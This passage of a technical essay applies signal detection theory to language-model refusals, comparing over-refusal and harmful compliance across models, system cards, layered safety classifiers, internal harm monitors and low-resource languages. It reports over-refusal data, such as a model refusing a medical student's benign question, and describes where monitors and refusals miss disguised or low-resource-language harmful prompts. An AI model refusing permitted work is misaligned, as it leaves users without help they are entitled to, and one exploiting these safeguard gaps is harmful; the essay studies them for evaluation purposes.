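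The exact d' of Llama-3-8B is less certain. Its 0.30% rate on toxic prompts comes from only two of 655 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 1.1%, which puts d' between 3.5 and 4.6. The benign rate adds almost no uncertainty because it was measured on 80,000 prompts. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B could also lie on the same ROC curve if the evidence of harm varied about 1.4 times as widely among benign requests as among harmful ones.

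A model in this audit can also score a hit by giving a harmless answer to a harmful request, because only unsafe answers count as harmful compliance. Consider a model that never refuses but gives harmless answers to 80% of harmful requests, perhaps because it doesn't know how to do the harm. Its hit rate would be 80% and its false-alarm rate zero, so its d' would be very high even though it hadn't told harmful requests from harmless ones.

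Something like this may have happened with Mistral-7B, which refused only 0.04% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of toxic ones. The formulas give it a d' of 4.44, higher than that of Llama-3-8B. To know whether it really discriminates that well, we would need the share of toxic prompts it refused, not counting those it answered safely.

The judges add another source of error. The two judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%, while both put over-refusal close to 9%. Changing the judge therefore lowers the model's d' from 4.4 to 3.6, a larger difference than the gap between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B.

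Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models of the same family behave alike across generations, and they infer that safety training matters more than size or architecture. The evidence is weak. Their tests of the difference between families gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.14. Within the Llama family, Llama-3-8B refused 17% of benign ToxiGen statements, about twice as many as its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, and more than twice as many as Llama-2-7B.

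### What a correlation across models can show

The figure of −0.032 depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without Airavata, the correlation is −0.40. Spearman's correlation, which is less affected by a single extreme model, is about −0.3 for all 21 models. The −0.032 is also imprecise, because with so few models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The 0.89 from 2024 should therefore be compared with a rank correlation of about 0.3 between the two refusal rates, again counting harmless answers as refusals. The link is much weaker than it was in 2024, but it may not have vanished.

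The equations z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c show what such a number means. If d' and c vary independently from model to model, the correlation between z(H) and z(FA) is

r = (Var(c) − Var(d')/4) / (Var(c) + Var(d')/4),

where Var is the variance across models. The result is 1 if only the threshold varies and −1 if only discrimination varies. It is zero when the standard deviation of d' is exactly twice that of c.

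A correlation of zero thus doesn't mean that thresholds are alike, or that they have nothing to do with over-refusal. It arises when differences in threshold push the two refusal rates together about as strongly as differences in discrimination push them apart. By this formula, Cui and colleagues' 0.89 implies that d' varied about half as much as c among their models. The 0.3 from the audit implies that d' varied about 1.5 times as much as c. (Converting rates to z leaves their order unchanged, so a rank correlation can go into the formula with little error.)

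This could reflect the choice of models as much as any change over time, because the correlation depends on which models are included. The audit includes several small regional models that do badly on both measures, as well as Qwen-2.5-7B, which complied with only 0.16% of toxic prompts and refused only 0.80% of benign ones.

A correlation across models also doesn't predict what will happen when a developer adjusts one model. Even if the correlation is weak, a developer who can only move the threshold will have to refuse more benign prompts in order to refuse more toxic ones. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 then refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and 55 points more of the hard benign ones. Its d' stayed at about 1.4 while c fell from 0.4 to −1.2. With the same system prompt, Mistral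 Large refused about 20 points more of the toxic prompts and 10 points more of the hard benign ones, which raised its d' from 1.9 to 2.3.

### The same models on other benign prompts

Results from recent models show how much d' depends on the choice of benign prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent each of 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets once to each of six commercial models. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The six models refused between 0.4% (a single prompt) and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts written to provoke refusals.

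The table combines these rates with each model's refusals on HarmBench's harmful requests. It leaves out Claude Opus 5 because a separate classifier stopped many requests to it.

| Model | HarmBench refused | XSTest refused | FalseReject refused | d' with XSTest | d' with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 45.2% | 4.29 | 2.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 0.4% | 27.1% | 4.03 | 1.99 |
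| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 3.58 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.2% | 2.8% | 36.7% | 3.48 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.2% | 0.8% | 26.3% | 2.97 | 1.19 |

Replacing one benign set with the other lowers d' by 1.6 to 2.0, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the five models on either set. The order of the models stays the same, which suggests that when models are tested on the same prompts, changing those prompts can shift their d' values without changing their ranking.

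A model that refuses more benign prompts than another on one benchmark may refuse fewer on a different one. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, Falcon3-7B refused more benign prompts than Teuken-7B on OR-Bench (9.5% against 4.6%) but fewer on ToxiGen (8% against 32%).

An even sharper reversal appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. On the standard English prompts, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of benign requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. Anthropic then generated harder prompts by disguising the intent of the harmful requests and adding long justifications or academic framing to the benign ones. On these, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of benign requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. From the standard to the harder prompts, Sonnet's d' falls from 5.55 to 3.52 and Opus's rises from 5.05 to 5.75.

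Anthropic traces the difference to how the models treat elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat them as attempts to establish false legitimacy. For example, it refused to tell a self-described medical student the common symptoms of chemical exposure, and cited the detailed background as one reason. Opus did not treat the added detail as evidence of harm. The same prompts can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another, so no ranking of models by d' holds for every set of prompts.

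### Refusals from more than one layer

A deployed product often contains more than one detector. Jordan distinguishes a provider's classifier, which stops a request before or during the reply, from the model's own written refusal and from a filter that checks the finished output. For Opus 5, about half of all refusals came from the classifier. It blocked 17.4% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. On HarmBench, the classifier blocked 34.6% of prompts and the model refused a further 59.7%.

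Opus 5's refusal rate on HarmBench is 94.3% when the blocks are included, among the highest of the six models. Counting only written refusals would rank it as the most permissive.

A system that refuses whenever either detector objects can only refuse more than each detector alone, on harmful and benign requests alike. If the two detectors err independently within each kind of request, the combined rates are

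H = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)  and  FA = 1 − (1 − FA₁)(1 − FA₂).

If two detectors each catch 80% of harmful requests and flag 5% of benign ones, and their errors are independent, together they catch 96% and flag 9.75%. The criterion c falls from 0.40 to −0.23, but d' also rises, from 2.49 to 3.05, because each detector catches harmful requests that the other misses. A single detector with its threshold lowered until it flagged 9.75% of benign requests would catch only 88% of harmful ones. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

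Adding a detector can also reduce d', if it flags many benign requests for each extra harmful one it catches. The rates for Opus 5 look like this:

| What refuses | HarmBench | OR-Bench, hard subset | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 34.6% | 17.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Opus 5, on requests the classifier let through | 91.3% | 7.5% | 2.80 | 0.04 |
| Either | 94.3% | 23.6% | 2.30 | −0.43 |

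On these prompts, the classifier lowered the threshold of the whole system and probably made its discrimination worse. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows what Opus 5 would have done with the blocked requests. The test is also somewhat unfair to the classifier, because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and misinformation, while the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic describes target a much narrower danger. Those safeguards are designed to block some activities with both offensive and defensive uses, so a few of these "false alarms" may be company policy.

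The detectors in that cybersecurity safeguard work in sequence. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a separate classifier model. The system blocks nothing that the probe lets through, so the system's hit and false-alarm rates can't exceed the probe's. Anthropic reports that on most interfaces, a flagged request to Claude Fable 5.1 goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The user may still get an answer, so an evaluator who recorded every flag as a refusal would overstate both rates.

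### Reading a system card

Anthropic's system cards report both kinds of error for the model without these production safeguards, which makes it possible to calculate d' and c. As in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the rate for harmful requests counts every harmless reply, including a safe redirection, so both quantities describe harmless replies more than refusals. Anthropic gives the results for Opus 4.6 in seven languages:

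| Language | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% | 5.05 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% | 5.36 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% | 5.22 | −0.08 |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% | 5.32 | −0.11 |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% | 5.17 | −0.19 |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% | 5.15 | −0.27 |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% | 5.31 | −0.36 |

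Opus 4.6 refuses almost three times as many benign requests in Arabic as in English, but it also gives fewer harmful answers in Arabic. Most of the difference between the languages comes from the threshold. The difference in c moves each z-score by 0.51, while the difference of 0.26 in d' moves each by only 0.13. Anthropic did not do this calculation but similarly suggests that the balance of caution is slightly different in some languages. The card gives no error margins by language, and at rates this close to 0% and 100% a few prompts can change d' noticeably, so the small differences in d' are weak evidence that discrimination differs between languages.

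In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic compares the bare model with the version on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The rate of harmless replies to harmful requests rises from 96.34% to 98.54%, and the rate of refusals of benign requests rises from 0.09% to 0.47%. The criterion falls from 0.67 to 0.21, while d' changes little (4.91 to 4.78). The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the model on claude.ai always reasons before answering, while the bare model's results combine replies with and without reasoning.

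Fable 5.1 always reasons first, which makes it easier to compare the bare model with the version on claude.ai. Anthropic reports that the bare model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. On claude.ai the rates were 99.53% and 0.34%, for a d' of 5.30 and a c of 0.05. The bare model's d' and c can't be calculated directly from a refusal rate of zero, and the log-linear correction requires the number of benign prompts, which Anthropic does not give alongside the result. If the bare model's true benign refusal rate were one in 10,000, its d' would be 5.33 and its c 1.05. If it were one in 2,000, they would be 4.90 and 0.84. In either case the claude.ai system prompt lowered the threshold substantially, but the published figures don't show whether it also improved discrimination.

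## Internal signals of harm compared with the model's own refusals

A model's internal processing may separate harmful requests from benign ones better than its refusals do, but refusal rates alone cannot show whether this is so. If it is, a developer could reduce both refusals of benign requests and answers to harmful ones by making better use of information already present in the model. This possibility matters especially for low-resource languages.

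Suppose that the evidence of harm inside a model has a discrimination of d'(internal), and that unrelated influences add noise to it before the model refuses or complies. If the noise is normal, independent of the evidence and σ times as widely spread, the refusals have

d'(refusals) = d'(internal) / √(1 + σ²).

If the internal evidence had a d' of 3 and the refusal decision added noise with the same standard deviation as the evidence, the refusals would have a d' of only 2.1. Moving the threshold could not recover the difference, but a monitor that read the evidence directly could.

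Some models help with harmful requests even though they recognise the harm when asked about it. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open-weight models on whether they recognised a harm and whether they gave guidance when the request took a practical form. The models both recognised the harm and gave guidance in 4% of cases involving human trafficking and 79% of those involving surveillance. These rates cover only harmful requests, so they can't separate discrimination ability from refusal threshold.

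### Different signals at two positions

The main evidence for an unused internal signal comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In a chat, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's request and open the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by both points.

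At each position, they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model had refused and one of harmless requests that it had accepted. They checked which cluster the model's errors lay closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. Just before the reply, the errors lay closer to the cluster that had received the same response, so accepted harmful requests were nearer the harmless cluster and refused harmless requests were nearer the harmful one.

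Among the errors, the accepted requests tended to have a stronger end-of-request signal than the refused ones. If a model refused whenever this signal exceeded a single threshold, every refused request would have a stronger signal than every accepted one, so something else must also affect the decision.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the pattern just before the reply, which is that the activations there might still represent harmfulness but get it wrong, causing the model's errors. To test this, they computed a harm direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and a refusal direction from the position just before the reply. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made models refuse it. The researchers then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the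 request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer for harmless requests to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for the harm direction is stronger than the one for the refusal direction, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" about a bomb request to "No". This direction may push the model towards negative words whatever the request, which would hide any effect on its estimate of harm. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggested, in reply to a reader, that the direction may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

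A model's signals for refusal and moral judgment can be distinct but still connected. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction for refusal with the direction for moral approval or disapproval, both just before the reply. The cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1, well within the range expected for unrelated directions. But swapping parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3 showed that refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, and only a little to the broader moral content that the model's moral judgments drew on. Llama's refusals drew on more of that content.

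A signal that is separate from the model's refusals may still be less accurate than they are. Zhao and colleagues examined requests on which the refusals had failed, where any detector with different errors will look good. Suppose a model handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and a monitor with independent errors classifies only 70% correctly. The monitor will correctly classify about 70 of the 100 requests the model got wrong, but misclassify about 270 of the 900 it got right.

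The same caution applies to Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built from the end-of-request clusters. In one group of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard flagged 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 17.8%. A lower threshold for flagging prompts could produce this gap on its own.

### Comparing detectors at a matched false-alarm rate

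Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt Latent Guard for 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On disguised prompts, the monitor flagged 89% of the harmful ones and 79% of the harmless ones in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 20% and 3% in Qwen3-32B. Its d' was 0.42 in Gemma and 1.04 in Qwen, so it discriminated better in Qwen even though it caught far fewer harmful prompts there.

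A monitor produces a score, so an evaluator can set its threshold anywhere, but a model's refusals usually provide just one operating point. The fair comparison is to set the monitor's threshold so that it flags as many benign prompts as the model refuses, then count the harmful prompts each catches.

Suppose a model refuses 8 of 20 harmful prompts and 2 of 20 benign ones. A monitor scores every prompt from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50, which catches 14 harmful prompts but also 8 benign ones. The three highest scores among the benign prompts are 91, 84 and 77, so raising the threshold to 80 leaves two false alarms, the same as the model. If only 7 harmful prompts score above 80, the monitor catches one fewer than the model, and its apparent advantage at 50 came from the lower threshold.

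The gain or loss has two parts. Suppose that those 7 prompts include 5 of the 8 that the model refused and 2 of the 12 that it answered. The monitor has lost three catches and added two. If H is the model's hit rate, and h(refused) and h(answered) are the monitor's hit rates on the harmful prompts that the model refused and answered, then

gain = (1 − H) × h(answered) − H × (1 − h(refused)).

In the example, this is .60 × 2/12 − .40 × 3/8 = −.05. A monitor adds to a model's refusals only if it catches prompts that the model answers, and these must outweigh the refused prompts that it misses.

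This method uses the monitor's actual scores, so it does not assume normal distributions or equal spread. However, it tests only one false-alarm rate, and a monitor that performs worse at that rate might perform better at another.

### Does a readout follow the request or the decision?

A monitor that catches more harmful requests than the model refuses might be a finer measure of how close the model came to refusing, rather than a measure of harm. It would then improve detection but would not provide an independent check. Harm labels alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

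Mishra and colleagues therefore used disagreements between models. They took two models, A and B, and kept only the requests that exactly one of them had refused. For each model they calculated π, the chance that a random request it had refused scored higher on its own readout than a random request it had answered. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

If the readout depends only on the request, both models rank the requests in the same order. B answered every request that A refused, so if π(A) is .70, π(B) must be .30, and Π is zero. If each readout follows its own model's decision, π(A) and π(B) can both be high. Values of .70 and .75, for example, give a Π of .45. A direct measure of the decision, the probability that the model's first word will begin a refusal, gives a similar Π of .45 to .49.

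A Π of zero does not prove that a readout measures harm. A classifier that only counts words also scores zero, because it takes no input from the model. If all the models shared some tendency to refuse, a readout of that tendency would score zero too.

### What the readouts caught

Familiar prompts are a poor test of these monitors. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate one set of harmful questions from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 99% on held-out prompts from the same sources. On prompts from new sources, the classifiers flagged 11% to 31% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 12% to 21% of ordinary instructions. These rates give a d' between −0.36 and 0.53, so the classifiers had lost most of their ability to discriminate, and a new threshold would not have helped much. Classifiers that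 used simple word counts instead of activations did about as well on familiar data. The activation classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect alarming words.

For their main test, Mishra and colleagues used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. One harmless prompt asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user "can murder" in an essay. The team tried 38 readouts, 19 at each position, using different methods and training data. The table gives medians over the 15 models. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts flagged at the model's own false-alarm rate, which had a median of 4.5%.

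| Detector | Caught | AUC | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% | .62 | .05 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% | .78 | .42 |
| Linear classifier on activations, end of request | 32% | .81 | .09 |
| Word-count classifier | 24% | .75 | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 33% | .79 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | .81 | 0 |

At the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the signal of harm, the readouts were largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, but they separated harmful from harmless requests no better than the refusals did. The original Latent Guard had a lower AUC than the word-count classifier in every model. The amount of training data does not explain this gap. Latent Guard was trained on only 100 examples of each kind and the word-count classifier on 2,000, but with 2,000 examples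 Latent Guard's AUC was still only .65.

A linear classifier, which learns how much weight to give each activation, did much better, but it only tied with a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text produced by a separate, smaller model. Under the normal model, the linear classifier's AUC of .81 corresponds to a d' of 1.24. The refusals' median rates give a d' of 1.23, so neither comparison suggests that the end-of-request signal was much better than the refusals.

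Just before the reply, Latent Guard did catch more than the refusals, with a median of 44% against 32%. These medians were taken separately, and the median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points. The readout caught significantly more than the refusals in 12 of the 15 models and significantly less in none. But its Π of .42 shows that it closely followed the model's own decision. Readouts built to predict refusal caught about as much (40% to 45%).

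Training on more examples of harm also made some of these readouts worse. With 100 examples of each kind, a linear classifier reading the position just before the reply caught 8.2 points more than the refusals. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its Π had fallen from .25 to .12. More labels should have helped if that position held a strong independent signal of harm. None of the 38 readouts was both largely independent of the decision and clearly better than the refusals.

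Part of the gain comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Another language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The readout just before the reply flagged 18% of the harmful prompts counted as answered, but the model had probably, in effect, refused some of these.

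The result also depends on the mix of prompts. On one kind of rewording, the models refused 5% of harmful prompts, while the end-of-request readouts detected as many as 26%. On another, the models refused 65%, and most of these readouts detected a smaller share than that.

There is one sign that the models can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones better than their refusals show. Mishra and colleagues set the classifiers' threshold to match the refusals' false alarm rate only on harmless prompts with alarming words. At that threshold, classifiers trained on the models' activations, using 2,000 examples of each kind, caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The sentence-embedding classifier gained only 3 points from the same training examples, so the activations held some information about alarming language that neither the refusals nor the embeddings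 reflected. But the activation classifiers also flagged at least 59% of another group of harmless prompts, while the models refused only 4% of them.

The prompts contained enough evidence for much better detection. Jev, a commercial classifier that sees only the text, caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. It is unknown whether the 15 models' activations hold that much evidence. Mishra and colleagues tested only two positions and fairly simple readouts, so they could have missed a signal spread over several positions. They also based each threshold on only about 24 flagged benign prompts per model.

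Together, the experiments suggest that the signals for harm and refusal are partly separate, but they do not show that the internal harm signal distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones much better than the model's refusals do. The two signals also miss many of the same harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that, at a 1% false alarm rate, a harm readout at the end of the request caught 66% of the harmful requests that a model refused but only 24% of those it answered.

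### Predicting a refusal is not detecting harm

Another way to look for internal knowledge is to ask the model. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each request had two paraphrases.

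Gondil used the usual formulas for d' and c but defined the signal as the model's own later refusal. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. If a model predicts that it will refuse a harmless question about stopping a computer program, and then refuses it, that counts as a hit. A model that discriminates poorly between harmful and benign requests could therefore get a very high d' on this measure, as long as it could predict its own mistakes.

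| Model | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

All four models predicted their own refusals well. Llama's d' was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's, but its accuracy was almost 16 points lower because it predicted refusal too readily. Gondil suggests that more conservative safety training might explain this bias. But a negative c in this test means Llama often predicted a refusal and then answered, which is different from refusing too much.

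Llama's exact d' and c are uncertain. They imply that the model wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, but it did so for 31% of the requests it consistently answered. Using the higher rate would lower d' to about 3.0 and c to about −1.0, indicating a slightly stronger bias towards predicting refusal.

Predictions were less reliable near the safety boundary, where a model refused some versions of a request and answered others. For these requests, d' ranged from 0.5 to 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for requests the model treated consistently. Gondil attributes the drop to variation in the behaviour itself, since it is hard to predict which of three paraphrases will trigger a refusal. Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that models are rarely truly undecided. But with three versions of each request, the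 rate can normally be only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the test could hardly have found rates in that range.

Measured accuracy can also depend on how refusal is defined. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

The models also rated each request's harmfulness from 1 to 5, which is closer to a test of harm detection. Gondil found more prediction errors on requests with higher ratings. Comparing the ratings with independent harm labels, at each model's own false-alarm rate, would show whether a model's ratings separate harmful from benign requests better than its refusals do.

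## Twenty-three languages: is harm unrecognised or recognised without a refusal?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may help with the same request in Yoruba. Perhaps it does not recognise the harm, or perhaps it recognises the harm and still does not refuse. Two teams studied this question in the same three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and reached opposite conclusions.

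Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the models separate harmful prompts from benign ones less well outside English, and they treat this as a main cause of the missing refusals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that much of the separation survives even in low-resource languages, but that harmful prompts in these languages get lower harm scores inside the model, often too low to trigger a refusal. If they are right, a developer could fix much of the problem with a few examples per language; otherwise, the model must first learn to tell harmful prompts from benign ones in those languages.

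Both teams used PolyRefuse, a test set that Wang and colleagues built by running English prompts through Google Translate. Its harmful prompts come from three existing collections and its benign prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The original covers 14 languages, and Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23.

### The case for poor separation

Wang and colleagues recorded the models' activations for harmful and benign prompts and used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. Each prompt's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The average over all prompts approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

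English scored highest in every model, at .50 in Llama, .39 in Qwen and .31 in Gemma. German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba scored between .20 and .32.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a steeper decline in a larger Qwen model:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | .356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | .169 | 24.7% |
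| Yoruba | .085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | .065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | .046 | 87.9% |

These results are the best support for the view that poor separation causes the failures, because the languages rank in almost the same order in both columns. The two rankings match much less closely in the 2025 data. In Llama, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German (.32 against .22), yet the model answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

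A model can also tell the groups apart even if its silhouette score is low, because the score counts every difference between prompts, not only differences in harm. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, and harmful and benign prompts differ by four standard deviations in just one of them. A detector that read this direction would have an AUC of .998. But the average distance between two prompts would be about 14.1 standard deviations within a group and 14.7 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of only .04, slightly below the score for Bashkir.

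A score taken at a single layer can also miss separation that exists at another layer. Wang and colleagues took their scores at the layer where the refusal signal was clearest, and they note that a model has to recognise harm before that stage. Ivanova found that the refusal signal in Bashkir was most similar to the English one at layers after the one used for the scores, while the signal in Tajik was most similar at layers before it.

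### The case for a surviving signal

Aziz and colleagues instead measured separation along a single harm direction, again a difference between average activations, computed from prompts in ten high-resource languages. Each prompt's harm score is how far its activations lie along this direction. They grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

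The harm score had an AUC above .85 in most languages and stayed far above chance in the weakest, even though the direction was defined without any prompts in low-resource languages. This is strong evidence that the signal was not completely lost. A misplaced threshold cannot lower an AUC, and mistakes in classifying the models' replies cannot affect this one because it uses the test set's labels.

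In all three models, harmful prompts had lower average scores in low-resource languages, so a threshold chosen on high-resource prompts often worked badly there, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and benign examples from the target language often improved classification.

### What the refusals show

The refusals show a different pattern. The table gives average refusal rates for the three models, based on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and the d' and c calculated from those rates.

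| Languages | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (10) | 87.9% | 1.1% | 3.47 | 0.57 |
| Medium-resource (7) | 78.9% | 1.7% | 2.92 | 0.65 |
| Low-resource (6) | 43.9% | 9.8% | 1.14 | 0.72 |

From high-resource to low-resource languages, refusals of benign prompts rose ninefold while refusals of harmful prompts halved, although Aziz and colleagues describe the benign refusals as staying low. Moving a threshold cannot raise one rate and lower the other. If the threshold alone had risen until the models refused 43.9% of harmful prompts, they would have refused about one benign prompt in 7,000 instead of one in ten.

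The fall in d' moves each z-score by 1.17, while the rise in c moves each by only 0.16. Judged by behaviour alone, the low-resource languages look like language C in the first section's example, where the model is worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

These values are rough, because they come from rates averaged over models and languages. Calculating d' and c separately for each of the 18 low-resource combinations and then averaging gives 1.25 and 0.82. The averages also hide very different cases:

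| Model and language | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 3.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.10 | 1.66 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Gemma's d' in Swahili is close to its value of 3.72 for high-resource languages, but its c is higher (0.62 in Swahili, 0.26 in high-resource languages), so the threshold does explain most of the difference. The same is true of Llama in Korean, a medium-resource language, where it refused half of the harmful prompts and none of the 500 benign ones.

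Qwen's refusals in Amharic and Yoruba barely depend on whether the prompt is harmful. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would pick Yoruba as Qwen's safest low-resource language, because Qwen refuses more harmful prompts in Yoruba than in any of the other five.

### How both findings can hold

Part of the conflict comes from the AUC scale, which can make large differences in discrimination look small. Under the normal model, an AUC of .85 corresponds to a d' of only 1.47, while the refusals in high-resource languages have a d' of 3.47, equivalent to an AUC of .993. A language with an internal AUC of .85 may therefore have lost a great deal of discrimination. Where the internal AUC is .95, the internal d' is 2.33, about twice the average d' of the low-resource refusals.

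The rest of the gap could arise when the model turns its evidence of harm into a decision. By the formula in the previous section, influences unrelated to harm can lower an internal d' of 2.33 to 1.14 in the refusals if they vary about 1.8 times as widely as the evidence. For example, a model that follows instructions unreliably in Khmer might refuse or comply for reasons that have little to do with harm.

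Mistakes in labelling the replies may also lower the measured d'. A human check of 600 low-resource replies found 127 refusals, of which GPT-4o-mini missed 13. It also wrongly labelled 32 of the other 473 replies as refusals. Suppose that these errors are equally common for harmful and benign prompts. A measured refusal rate r then corresponds to a true rate of

(r − .068) / (.898 − .068),

where .068 is the share of non-refusals labelled as refusals and .898 is the share of refusals labelled correctly. The corrected rates are about 45% for harmful prompts and 4% for benign ones. They give a d' of about 1.7 and a c of about 0.96, so the threshold explains more of the change than the raw rates suggest, though still less than discrimination does.

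Another judge model, Qwen3Guard, shifts the results in the opposite direction. For Qwen's Burmese replies, it raises the measured refusal rate from 8.4% to 26.8% on benign prompts but only from 29.5% to 31.8% on harmful ones, which lowers d' from 0.84 to 0.15. Because the judges differ so much, the exact loss of discrimination in any one low-resource language remains uncertain. Replies that neither refuse nor help add to this uncertainty, since the labelling rules count most of them as non-refusals.

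### A moved threshold or moved evidence

Even a pure change in c does not show that a model demands more evidence before it refuses. Write m(harmful) and m(benign) for the average evidence in each group and t for the threshold, all in units of the common standard deviation. Then

z(H) = m(harmful) − t  and  z(FA) = m(benign) − t,

so that

c = t − (m(harmful) + m(benign)) / 2.

Raising t by 0.5 and lowering both averages by 0.5 have exactly the same effect on c, d' and both refusal rates.

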